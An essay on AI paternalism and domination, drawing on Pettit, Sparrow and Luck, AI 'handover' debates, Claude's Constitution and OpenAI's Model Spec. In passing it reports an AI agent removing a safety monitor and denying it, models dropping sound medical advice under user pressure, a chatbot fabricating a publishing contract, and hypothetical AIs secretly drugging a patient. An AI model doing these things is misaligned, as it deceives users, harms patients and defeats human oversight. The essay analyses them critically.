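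A majority vote allows fewer harmful acts than a single caretaker does and prevents fewer helpful ones. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates harmful acts but also prevents two-thirds of the helpful ones, so it makes sense only when the possible harm is much worse than the missed benefit. It also gives each caretaker a veto. In Los Angeles, a lawsuit by a few groups held up the city's cat programme for a decade. The delay may have protected wildlife, but it may also have kept the programme from sparing cats.

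Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that caretakers in this position should share their reasons before acting, defer to the group or, failing that, be more reluctant to act than they would be alone. Five caretakers would each have to reduce their chance of wrongly approving a harmful act from 20% to 4.4% to bring the group's risk back down to 20%. This advice can go wrong when one of them knows something important that the others refuse to consider, as when a vet is sure that a dog has pyometra and shouldn't wait for the others to agree.

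Suppose five AI systems, built by different companies, help to manage the ill woman's care, and any of them could slip the drug into her prescriptions. If treating her against her will would be wrong, and each system has an independent 20% chance of concluding otherwise, she will probably get the drug. With twenty systems, the chance that she gets it is 99%. A developer could test each system separately, find that it respects her refusal four times out of five, and badly underestimate her risk. No system should act on its own judgment that an override is justified, even if that judgment is usually good, because the others may have considered the same case and decided against it.

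### Why copies of one model are not independent

All these figures are based on the assumption that the caretakers make their mistakes independently. Copies of one AI model don't, because they have the same training. If one misjudges a case because of something it never learned, the others probably will too.

If five copies always gave the same answer, the chance that at least one of them wrongly approved a harmful act would be 20% instead of 67%. The curse would disappear, but voting would no longer reduce the risk, because a majority, or even all five, would also approve the act 20% of the time. A hospital that required five copies to agree before overriding a patient might believe it had reduced the risk to 0.03% when it was still 20%.

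Real copies make partly independent judgments, because they may see different information and developers usually build some randomness into the copies' answers. Suppose that all five copies share one judgment half the time and judge independently the other half. The chance that at least one approves the harmful act is then about 44%, and the chance that all five do is about 10%, which is a high risk of error for a rule that requires unanimity. Using models from several companies would help, but those models learn from much of the same text and may share some mistakes.

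Vets' opinions are not fully independent either. For decades vets taught that early spaying prevents mammary tumours, apparently relying on a single paper from 1969, so their agreement did not amount to many separate pieces of evidence. Gry Løberg, a Norwegian behaviour specialist, told Science Norway that neutering was becoming more accepted in Norway, perhaps because more vets were training abroad and bringing foreign habits home. Norwegian vets' agreement with American colleagues may therefore reflect their training rather than their own findings.

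Disagreement between countries about sterilizing dogs has been useful to researchers. Because Swedes left most of their dogs intact, insurers there could record how often mammary tumours develop in females that keep their ovaries. If every country had sterilized dogs as routinely as the United States, researchers would have had far fewer intact females to study. Similarly, if everyone followed one AI's advice, a mistake in it could go unnoticed for a long time because there might be nobody left who had acted differently to compare with.

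## Freedom under a kind superior

Marvin Minsky warned in *Life* magazine in 1970 that once computers got control, people might never get it back. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets" (quoted in Sparrow 2023, *Friendly AI will still be our master*). Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak found the idea appealing. He said in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet" and have someone take care of them all the time (reported in Luck 2024, *Freedom, AI and God*).

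An AI that kept people in this way might treat them very well and override nobody. It might, for example, honour the seriously ill woman's refusal of treatment. But if it could slip the drug into one of her other prescriptions whenever it liked, she would keep her choice only because the AI let her. Sparrow thinks that is enough to make her unfree.

### What domination is

Sparrow draws on Philip Pettit, a philosopher of republicanism, here meaning a tradition of thought about what makes people free. Pettit thinks freedom has to be more secure than it is under the more familiar idea of negative liberty, which says you are free as long as nobody stops you from doing what you want. He describes a bridled horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes. The rider can pull on the reins at any moment, so the horse is not free.

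Pettit calls this condition domination. One party dominates another to the extent that three things are true:

1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary, in this sense, when the person subjected to it has no control over it, so nothing forces the powerful party to respect her interests as she sees them. It need not be random or cruel. A guardian who works out what is good for her and imposes it, ignoring her own view, is therefore dominating her, even if the guardian is right.

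The second condition explains how people can be free under laws. A tax office interferes with nearly everyone, but in a democracy people can dispute the bill, campaign against the tax and vote out the government that imposed it. Pettit calls this contestation, and it has to be effective, so a government that listens to complaints and then does as it likes does not meet the standard.

Interference and domination can therefore occur separately, as the table shows.

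| | People can effectively contest the power | People cannot contest it |
|---|---|---|
| The power interferes | A tax office in a democracy | An AI that secretly treats the woman |
| The power does not interfere | A hospital that respects her refusal and answers to the courts | An AI that respects her refusal but could ignore it |

### Sparrow's case against a friendly AI

Many people who worry about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more intelligent than people at nearly everything, hope to make it friendly, so that it cares about human interests. Sparrow thinks that success would still be a disaster for freedom. Luck sets out his argument in four steps:

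1. We should want to be free.
2. Anyone who wants to be free should want to live without a dominating power.
3. A friendly superintelligent AI would be such a power, so wanting to avoid domination means wanting no such AI.
4. It would therefore be better if nobody built one.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only when it was in our interest would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. Its kindness would affect how it used its power but wouldn't give anyone a way to resist that power.

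Sparrow says that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". The powerful must justify what they do in terms that people accept, and people who remain unconvinced must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing the government. A superintelligent AI might give excellent justifications, but it could defeat any attempt to remove it. Sparrow grants that an AI could be useful if it asked people what they want and then carried it out, like a civil service that leaves the lawmaking to others. But a superintelligent AI that did this would be listening only because it chose to, since people could not force it to.

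A defender could go further and suppose that the AI will never want to act against people. Sparrow replies that it still could if it wanted to. To preserve freedom, its designers would have to make it incapable of wanting to, and he sees three problems with that. A machine limited in this way might not be a real agent, designers probably couldn't impose the limits on a superintelligence, and if they succeeded, they might permanently lock in a mistaken idea of human interests. The last problem is the most serious for anyone who wants a kind caretaker, because an AI that can correct its understanding of what is good for people can also make that understanding worse.

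Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test: free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are much richer than others. People living under a superintelligence would have reason to pander to it, much as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them. Planning would also be harder, because they would have to guess how the AI might react. Even if the AI had done nothing to her, the ill woman might stop mentioning that she hopes to see her grandson start school, in case the AI took this as a sign that she didn't really mean her refusal.

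This test depends on people judging their position accurately, as Sparrow acknowledges. People who had grown up with a kind AI might not feel afraid or flatter anyone. By Pettit's definition the AI would still dominate them, but Sparrow would need another explanation of what was wrong with their lives.

Counting mere ability as domination also raises a difficulty. A large enough group of your neighbours could overpower you tonight, and if that ability makes you unfree, nobody has ever been free. Sparrow could answer that the neighbours would first have to agree on a plan, that some would refuse, and that the police might come, whereas a single superintelligence would only have to change its mind. That is a good answer, but it makes domination depend on how many independent obstacles stand in the way. Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, so many AI systems that check one another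 might be less dominating than a single ruler. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, objects to the single ruler. He sees every person and every group as a coalition of conflicting wills, and thinks no single force can be trusted with authority over all of them.

### The same argument applied to God

Luck uses air travel to explain why the best outcome matters so much. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home without needing to know the odds of a crash. Likewise, if life under a friendly AI would be bad, and the alternatives to building one are no worse, there is no need to calculate how likely the AI is to be friendly.

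He tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the AI with God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a being would also be perfectly good, because it would know the best action and nothing would tempt it to do anything else. For the test, God only needs to be able to intervene in the world, even if God never has. If Sparrow's third step holds for this being, people should not want a good God to exist, which will surprise many believers and some atheists.

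Luck then looks for a difference that would save God from the argument, and considers four:

- **God's goodness.** God would understand people's interests better than they do and would act only for good reasons. But people would have no control over what God did, so by Pettit's standard the interference would still be arbitrary.
- **Consultation.** God might ask people's opinion before flooding the world, but they could not remove God from power if they disliked the decision.
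- **Fixed desires.** A perfectly good being cannot want to do wrong, yet philosophers do not usually conclude that God is not an agent.
- **Equality.** God would fail the eyeball test even more clearly than an AI would.

The third comparison also weakens one of Sparrow's own points. Most people cannot want to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. A machine that could not want to be unfriendly might therefore be an agent too. Sparrow would still have his other two objections to fixing its desires.

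People can decide whether to build an AI, but not whether God exists. God is also good by definition, whereas an AI's developers could be wrong about its goodness. Both differences matter in practice, but neither saves Sparrow's argument. It already assumes that the AI is friendly, and if ordinary kindness does nothing to reduce domination, perfect goodness doesn't either.

### When losing freedom might be worth it

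Luck finds no difference, so he rejects the first step of the argument. He imagines that humanity develops a friendly AI, uses it to transform itself, and becomes decadent and fearful. To protect its luxuries, humanity decides to attack every alien civilization that might one day threaten it. If the AI cannot act against human interests, humanity destroys or subjugates all other intelligent life. If the AI can, it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it.

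He concludes that people should want optimal freedom instead of maximal freedom. The ideal superior would leave them as free as possible while keeping the power to interfere when interfering was right. It would count the loss of freedom as a reason against interfering. It would not step in when a parent scolded a child slightly too harshly, but it would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette.

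All these examples involve harm to others, so they support giving an AI the power to prevent atrocities but not power over what medicine a woman takes. Preventing harm doesn't usually require domination either, since police and courts stop cruel parents under laws that people can contest. Luck's alien example is harder because all of humanity favours the attack, so a guardian that humanity could remove would be useless. A follower of Pettit might reply that humanity is dominating the aliens and that the aliens should have a say too. The AI would then still be accountable, but to everyone it affected rather than to humanity alone.

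Luck finds better support for his view in child-rearing. The philosopher Anca Gheaus accepts that parents have dominating power over their children, because removing that power would deprive children of things they need more, such as good care and intimacy. But she wants parents to use the least dominating arrangement that provides these things. An AI that followed her rule would need much less power than Luck's guardian. For example, it can diagnose a disease without being able to change a prescription, so the need for diagnosis doesn't justify letting it control the pharmacy. Luck notes that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and he uses the comparison only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

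Anyone who accepts Pettit's definition will find it hard to deny that an unstoppable AI would dominate people, whatever its motives, so the dispute depends mainly on the first step, "we should want to be free." This could mean that freedom is one good among several, or that it outweighs all the others. Sparrow needs something close to the second meaning to conclude that a friendly AI should not exist, but he does not quite hold it. He allows that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, although he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the kind of agent that ought to have such power. Both think domination counts against a friendly AI, but they disagree about how much.

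### Whether being well kept is a good life

People in Silicon Valley argued about that loss throughout November 2026. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes "handover", in which people give a benevolent AI control of their future. Someone who builds AI at a large company told her that this was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence exists, and that it was much better than everyone dying. Others are more enthusiastic, including the essayist Scott Alexander. She quotes him as saying he would tell a godlike AI to "arrange the world as you see fit", if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned with their interests.

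Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, and she does not think the result would be good even if they did. People would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilization they no longer directed. She cannot see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to this arrangement. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another once machines did all the work.

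There is a serious case that people could live well in the care of a kind, more capable AI. Everyone starts life in the care of far more powerful adults, and many people remember childhood fondly. Many adults depend on others for everything, and their lives are no less worth living. Perhaps humanity would lose only its collective control over the direction of civilization, and each person would remain free to choose friends, hobbies and a place to live. Few people have much influence over that direction now, so most might notice little change.

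Small freedoms like these matter, and a life full of them could be happy. But people with little influence today can still gain more by joining others, as the voters who removed Indira Gandhi did, and an irreversible handover would permanently end that possibility. If the AI could withdraw personal freedoms at any time, people would have them only by permission, like the horse let out in the field for an afternoon. Their contentment would not be enough to show that the arrangement was acceptable, because their preferences might have adapted to what the AI allowed.

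It is hard to dispute that being a happy pet is better than being dead, but this compares a pet's life only with the worst alternative. The companies that make this comparison are also building the technology that creates the danger, much as a family's condition makes spaying good for a stray. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that every other plan he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

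It is unclear how many people in the field want a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and says the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has denied that he or his company supports it. Williams doubts the denial because of what Amodei and other Anthropic leaders have written, but Mowshowitz finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

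### Appeal, exit and removal

A caretaker might keep some of its power without dominating anyone if people had effective ways to control it. Suppose an AI runs the hospital where the ill woman is a patient. She could have the right to appeal to a panel of people, to move to another hospital and, together with others, to remove the AI.

An appeal helps only if the panel can get information the AI didn't select and reach its own conclusions. A panel that asked another copy of the AI for advice might learn nothing new. The right to leave requires somewhere decent to go, which a patient would not have if the same model ran every hospital. Removal is the most powerful of the three safeguards, because people can replace a bad caretaker without proving that any particular decision was wrong. But it can become useless even if the off switch works. A retired teacher whose pension only the AI can manage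 will hesitate to switch it off, because she might lose her income.

If the AI could ignore all three, they would not end its domination. It would obey the panel out of goodwill, and its patients would depend on that goodwill as before. Human governments can ignore courts and elections too, but they need other people's cooperation to do it. Indira Gandhi called the election of 1977 herself and left office when she lost. To stay on, she would have needed the help of police, soldiers and officials, many of whom might have refused. An AI that ran the police and the government offices itself would not need anyone's help.

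Rights against an AI therefore count as control only if something other than the AI can enforce them. People might keep control of its computers and electricity, or use other AI systems to enforce the rules. According to Mowshowitz, the computer scientist Boaz Barak favours a version of the second approach, in which people stay in charge with the help of AI monitoring, and well-behaved systems stay ahead of dangerous ones. Barak thinks this will fail on the current path. Even if it worked, the monitoring systems would have great power over people, so someone would have to be able to remove them as well.

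Rights that the AI could ignore would still be worth having. A patient's appeal might show a kind AI that it had misjudged her. If the AI had always obeyed the panel and one day refused, everyone would know that something had changed, but they might no longer be able to do anything about it. People who want enforceable rights therefore need to secure them while they can still switch the AI off.

### A neutered dog with an excellent owner

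Bess, the imaginary spayed Labrador, might have an owner who walks her twice a day, notices when she is in pain and would never give her up. The owner still decides where she goes, whom she meets and whether a vet removes her ovaries. Bess can resist a bath, but she cannot contest the decision to spay her, because she does not know anyone made it. Her owner therefore dominates her by Pettit's definition, even while caring for her well.

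Bess's owner would still dominate her if she had been left intact. An owner who decides not to spay a dog can usually reverse that decision a month later, so the dog keeps her ovaries only as long as the owner allows it. Sterilization is one use of the owner's power, and forbidding it would leave nearly all the others. Healey and Pepper can accept this because they reject pet keeping as a whole. But for anyone who thinks it is acceptable for some people to keep dogs, the fact that Bess's owner dominates her can't settle whether spaying her was wrong.

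Domination also seems to do less harm to a dog than to a person. Bess may try hard to please her owner, but she does not plan next year around the owner's moods or feel insulted by her status. She is still at risk, because her owner could fall ill, run out of money or marry someone who hates dogs, and she could do nothing to protect herself.

Other people can protect Bess to some extent. A law against cruelty limits what any owner may do, and Norway's rules require a vet to justify each sterilization by the dog's health or welfare or another specific reason. Such rules give Bess no control over her owner, so on a strict reading of Pettit the domination continues. But her safety no longer depends entirely on one person's kindness, and for a dog that may be the best protection available. The ill woman can object, appeal and organize with others, so an AI that offered her only kindness and outside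 rules would deny her a kind of control that Bess could never use.

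## What AI systems may do when a user's choice would harm the user

An AI that thinks someone is making a bad choice can do a lot without taking control. Suppose the seriously ill woman asks the AI assistant that keeps her calendar to cancel her first treatment appointment, and the assistant thinks she should go. The table lists the assistant's options, from mildest to most drastic.

| Response | What the assistant does | Is it paternalistic? |
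|---|---|---|
| Inform | Tells her how long patients like her live with and without the treatment | No |
| Warn | Adds that it thinks cancelling is a mistake | No, unless it exaggerates or keeps pressing her |
| Decline to help | Tells her it won't cancel, and that she can ring the clinic herself | Usually not |
| Alert someone else | Tells her daughter without her agreement | Yes |
| Restrict | Blocks calls to the clinic for a week | Yes |
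| Override outright | Adds the drug to another prescription | Yes |

The last three go against her wishes for her own good, so each overrides her to some degree. An alert is the mildest because it leaves the next step to another person, who can talk to her.

Declining to help someone is different from preventing them from acting. A friend who won't drive you to a casino only withholds his own help, while a friend who hides your car keys stops you from driving there yourself. On Dworkin's definition, only the second friend interferes with your liberty. Shiffrin would still call the first friend's refusal paternalistic if he refused because he trusted his own judgment about your life more than yours.

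The difference between declining to help and overriding a user's choice shrinks as people come to depend on the assistant. If the clinic accepts cancellations only from AI systems, the woman cannot cancel without one. If every assistant on the market runs on the same model, one company's policy of declining amounts to a ban. An assistant that lies to her by saying it has cancelled overrides her choice just as blocking her calls would.

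### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Developers now publish rules that cover some of these choices. In January 2026 Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution*, which describes Claude's intended character and behaviour. The company asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and also to care about their long-term wellbeing. Claude should encourage people to rely on it only in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve should get help learning.

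When a legal activity would endanger only the person asking about it, Anthropic tells Claude to weigh that person's welfare against their autonomy and generally to favour autonomy. Claude should always point people to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever a business using Claude has instructed. A user can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help while they talk about personal struggles, but only if nothing indicates that they are in danger.

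Claude may openly refuse a task it objects to, but it may not deliberately do poor work while pretending to do its best. Anthropic prefers Claude to raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic steps by itself. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to rule out reporting serious human wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, partly because it doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough yet. That rule covers misconduct, not users who endanger themselves, but the same doubt about judgment applies to a model contacting a user's family.

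This leaves much to Claude's judgment. Anthropic explains that fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw, so it keeps absolute prohibitions for a few especially dangerous behaviours. The legal scholar Yuval Shany would like more detail. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, he points out that Anthropic says it might issue guidance on where to draw lines in medical or psychological advice, but explains little about where that guidance would come from. Those are the areas where a user's autonomy and wellbeing most often conflict.

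### What OpenAI asks of GPT

OpenAI reorganized the equivalent document for its GPT models, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models which take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes supporting human agency as helping people understand their situation, make their own choices and act on them. Care means considering everyone the work affects, following social and professional norms, and being reliable.

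GPT's behavior toward users is based on faithfulness, which requires understanding what people actually want instead of following their words literally. This could easily become an excuse for paternalism, since a model that interprets people's instructions can claim they want almost anything. OpenAI tries to prevent this in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgment in place of theirs. The passage distinguishes predicting someone's consent from having it. GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but if it predicts that the user will have second thoughts, it must not treat that prediction "as a decision the user has already made".

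OpenAI also ranks its rules by who can change them. No message in a conversation can override the top-level rules. Only OpenAI can change the second level, which it adjusts to the product and the user's age. Developers can change some of the remaining rules, and users can switch off others by asking. The weakest rules, called guidelines, no longer apply when the context shows that the user wants something else. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new text with the August version, OpenAI wants to keep as many instructions as possible at this level, to give users the most discretion and keep GPT from being overprotective. OpenAI also tells GPT not to give unwanted lectures when users ask for help.

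### A legal but dangerous choice

An experienced climber might ask for help preparing to climb a cliff alone and without a rope. The climb is legal, and he is the one who would be hurt if he fell. Under either company's rules, the model should probably mention any risk he seems to have overlooked and then help him prepare. It should not secretly try to stop him, for example by canceling his train ticket.

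The two models would reach the same response in different ways. Claude has to weigh the climber's welfare against his autonomy, so it might push back more against a nervous beginner with the same plan. GPT starts from ranked defaults, some of which the climber can switch off. Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's approach as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as an attempt to shape character, and thinks the gap between them has widened. Ranked rules make it easier for the climber to predict how the model will respond. But Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases. One hard case would be a climber who adds that he doesn't much care whether he falls. He might be joking or suicidal, and a soft paternalist would want the model to find out which before saying more about routes.

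The companies can also change these rules whenever they like. OpenAI has issued eight versions of the Model Spec since May 2024. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz thinks it is far too early to make Anthropic's document hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft on some of the hardest questions people have faced. That is sensible advice about drafting, but on Pettit's account of freedom, a climber who keeps his choice only because a company's current rules favour it has that choice by the company's permission.

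### Restraint from a model that may be right

Both companies want restraint even from a model that is confident and correct. Anthropic grants that Claude might conclude that some forbidden act would be good, and that people would agree if they had the same evidence. But they don't have it, and Anthropic wants Claude to be an AI that people can rightly trust without it. Because people can't yet check an AI's motives and reasoning well, the company considers it much too dangerous to build AI systems that escape human control, even if some would do good.

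The argument holds even if the model is right. Two models could be equally sure that the ill woman should have the treatment, one because it understands her well and the other because a subtle flaw from training makes it care too much about survival statistics. If nobody can tell them apart, allowing the good model to act also allows the flawed one to act. Anthropic adds that every copy of a flawed model would tend to make the same mistakes.

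日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's top-level rules include a similar principle, which became a separate principle in October. GPT's judgment does not take priority over legitimate decisions by the people responsible for overseeing it, because GPT may be wrong even when it is confident. GPT must cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, pause or replace it, and should raise any disagreement through proper channels. In the off-switch game, an AI has less reason to consult people as it becomes more certain, but OpenAI wants its rule to hold even when GPT is certain.

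Recent evidence supports caution. A week before the new Model Spec appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

Keeping an AI under human control doesn't by itself protect the woman, because a perfectly obedient model would treat her by force if its developer told it to. OpenAI's separate concern for people's autonomy and intellectual freedom protects her more. Because of that concern, OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very large scale.

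One of these two reasons may outlast the other. Better tests could one day show that a model's judgment is reliable, and Anthropic expects to give Claude more latitude as trust grows. Even then, the woman would have just as strong a claim to decide about her own treatment. Anthropic acknowledges and accepts that, in the meantime, restraint will sometimes mean a model lets someone come to harm even though its judgment was right.

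### Crisis alerts in ChatGPT

OpenAI already goes beyond advice for some of its younger users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. The following month OpenAI introduced parental controls, which include a crisis alert.

The alert works only if a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts. Software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained staff reviews any case it flags. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. Parents cannot otherwise read their child's conversations. OpenAI gave no error rate at the launch. It admitted that some alerts would be false alarms, and said it preferred that to staying silent.

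False alarms are hard to avoid because few teenagers are in acute danger at any one time. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 are in danger, and the software flags 90 of them and 1% of the others. It flags 999 teenagers who are safe, so about 8% of its flags are correct. Staff review could remove most of these false alarms. If reviewers pass on 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, parents receive 81 warranted alerts and about 50 unwarranted ones, but the parents of 19 teenagers in danger get no alert. The real numbers could be much better or worse than these invented ones, but any such system has to trade missed cases against false alarms.

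Some critics thought the controls came too late and did too little, since a teenager can log out or open another account. Many adult users, annoyed that OpenAI had also begun passing sensitive conversations to a more cautious model, demanded that the company treat them like adults. In January 2026 OpenAI started estimating which accounts belong to under-18s from signals such as the age of the account and the hours when it is active. This extends protection to teenagers who lie about their age, but an adult wrongly classed as a minor has to prove their age, for instance with a selfie.

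An alert to parents is easier to justify than one to the ill woman's daughter. A 14-year-old in a crisis may fall well short of the competence the decision requires, and death is irreversible. The alert also hands the decision to people who know the child, which fits OpenAI's rule that GPT should involve trusted adults when the safety of a user aged 13 to 17 is at stake. The case for an alert is weaker when home is part of the problem. A boy who is suicidal because his father beats him may be in more danger once his father gets the alert. Alerts may also lead other teenagers to stop confiding in anything that could report them.

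### Models that give in

Rules about restraint protect people only if models follow them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An AI model wrote prompts to test each rule, and other models judged the answers. When each company's own model did the judging, Anthropic's model complied about 82% of the time, OpenAI's about 76% and Google's 64%. Developers have since replaced those models, but OpenAI says its current ones do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec.

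Some of the failures came from the rules. OpenAI's rule at the time was that the model should try to prevent imminent harm, but should also "avoid overstepping" and offer only generic safety advice with a disclaimer. The judges therefore marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which is the most useful thing an AI can explain to someone with a person whose heart has stopped. A developer too anxious about paternalism can end up discouraging a model from informing people, even though informing them isn't paternalistic.

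A tendency to please people can also lead models to stop informing them. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 450 cases drawn from clinical guidelines, divided equally between children, older adults and animals. The researchers told each model to act as a doctor or vet, while another model played the parent, adult child or pet owner and talked to it for up to five rounds. In some conversations this caregiver just asked what to do, and in others the caregiver wanted a specific treatment that the evidence showed to be worse. The patient's medical facts stayed the same throughout.

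When the caregiver expressed no preference, five of the six main models gave appropriate advice in 88% to 96% of cases. Among the cases each model had got right, a caregiver who pushed for the worse option raised the share in which the model gave inappropriate advice within five rounds by 10 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 19% of these cases when the caregiver expressed no preference. When the caregiver wanted the worse option, the share was 7% at the first reply, 42% after one follow-up and 70% by the fifth round. In one conversation, it offered an unnecessary acid-suppressing drug for a baby's ordinary spit-up while still objecting to the drug on medical grounds.

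Practical worries were the most persuasive. GPT-5.6 Sol gave in 34% of the time when the caregiver only asked for the worse treatment, and 65% of the time when the caregiver also stressed what they could manage at home. Such worries can be legitimate. A vet should adapt a treatment plan for an owner who works nights, for example, and the researchers allowed for established alternatives to the recommended treatment. But even when the recommended treatment is impractical, an easier one may be unsafe.

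The test has limits. Its simulated caregiver presses for the same thing through five rounds and may be more stubborn than most real caregivers, and another AI model judged nearly all the answers. But two medical trainees who reviewed 60 of the conversations found the same pattern, with more slips when the caregiver wanted the worse treatment.

For 112 of the cases involving older adults, Mishra and colleagues compared the effect of the patient asking for the worse option with the effect of the patient's adult child asking for it. Overall, they could not distinguish the two effects. The models also often failed to ask caregivers what the patient wanted. Yet it matters a great deal who is asking, because an ill woman's refusal of a drug settles whether she gets it, while her daughter's preference does not. When the patient is the one asking, the test may even count some respect for an informed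 choice as a failure.

The medical advice should not change in either case. A model can tell the woman that the drug would probably add years to her life, and then help her refuse it. An AI vet might advise an owner to wait until his German shepherd is grown before castrating the dog. If it changes its answer to five months two messages later because the owner is tired of the mounting, it has not respected anyone's autonomy, since the dog had no say and the owner has lost the honest advice he came for.

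People can also hand over decisions to an AI without asking for anything unwise. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised them for months, then told him it had negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and named a place where he could sign it. Nobody came, because the chatbot had made it all up. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation.

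Ji's main concern, which is less dramatic, is that people may drift into a new life without realizing it. Drawing on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, he distinguishes drifting from opting for a new life knowing what one gives up, and from being pushed into it by someone else. An AI that ranks careers for a student may make one path look sensible and lead her to stop considering the others, so that she feels she opted when she really drifted. Ji argues this through examples and does not measure how often it happens. The usual safeguards would miss this harm because the student can overrule the AI at any time but never thinks of doing so.

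### Guidance that people ask for

*Positive Alignment*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, proposes building AI that actively helps people live well. The researchers compare AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which learned a lot about treating mental illness but less about what makes a life go well. Likewise, an AI can avoid every harm its developers list and still be flattering, distracting or of little use. Developers who fix such faults one at a time often find each one only after it has hurt someone. The researchers suggest that a model trained to help people flourish might avoid many of these faults from the start. They have not trained such a model, so they present this as a possibility, supported by an analogy.

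They recognize that the idea could become paternalistic if developers built in their own values, nudged users towards them and called the nudges kind. To address this, they distinguish guidance that people consent to from guidance that experts impose. Some users may want an assistant that just does what it is told. Others may choose one that holds them to their long-term goals, in which case it acts on their authority.

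*Positive Alignment* raises the question of when a system might resist a user's stated wishes but does not answer it. The paper favours a broad definition of flourishing and leaves later work to settle what models should aim for and how to test it. It says both individuals and communities should choose those aims, which offers little help when they disagree, as when a woman's community disapproves of how she lives.

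OpenAI has answered a small version of that last question. 日本時事新聞 describes an example from the new Model Spec in which a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI considers it a mistake to place the order without comment, because that ignores the earlier request, or to refuse flatly, because that gives the earlier request too much weight. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding. Alice, whose assistant soothed away her worries about her diet, would have been better off if it had asked her that question.

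Asking the user works for cake because a wrong answer does little damage. A man who is trying to stop gambling might ask his assistant to block payments to casinos, then tell it at two in the morning to lift the block. If it asks whether he means it, he will say yes. He could prepare for this by agreeing in advance that the block lifts only 24 hours after he asks. The delay would restrict him, but on terms he had set and could still end. If the assistant imposed the same delay without his agreement, it would be treating him as incompetent to manage his money, and it would need some evidence that he was.
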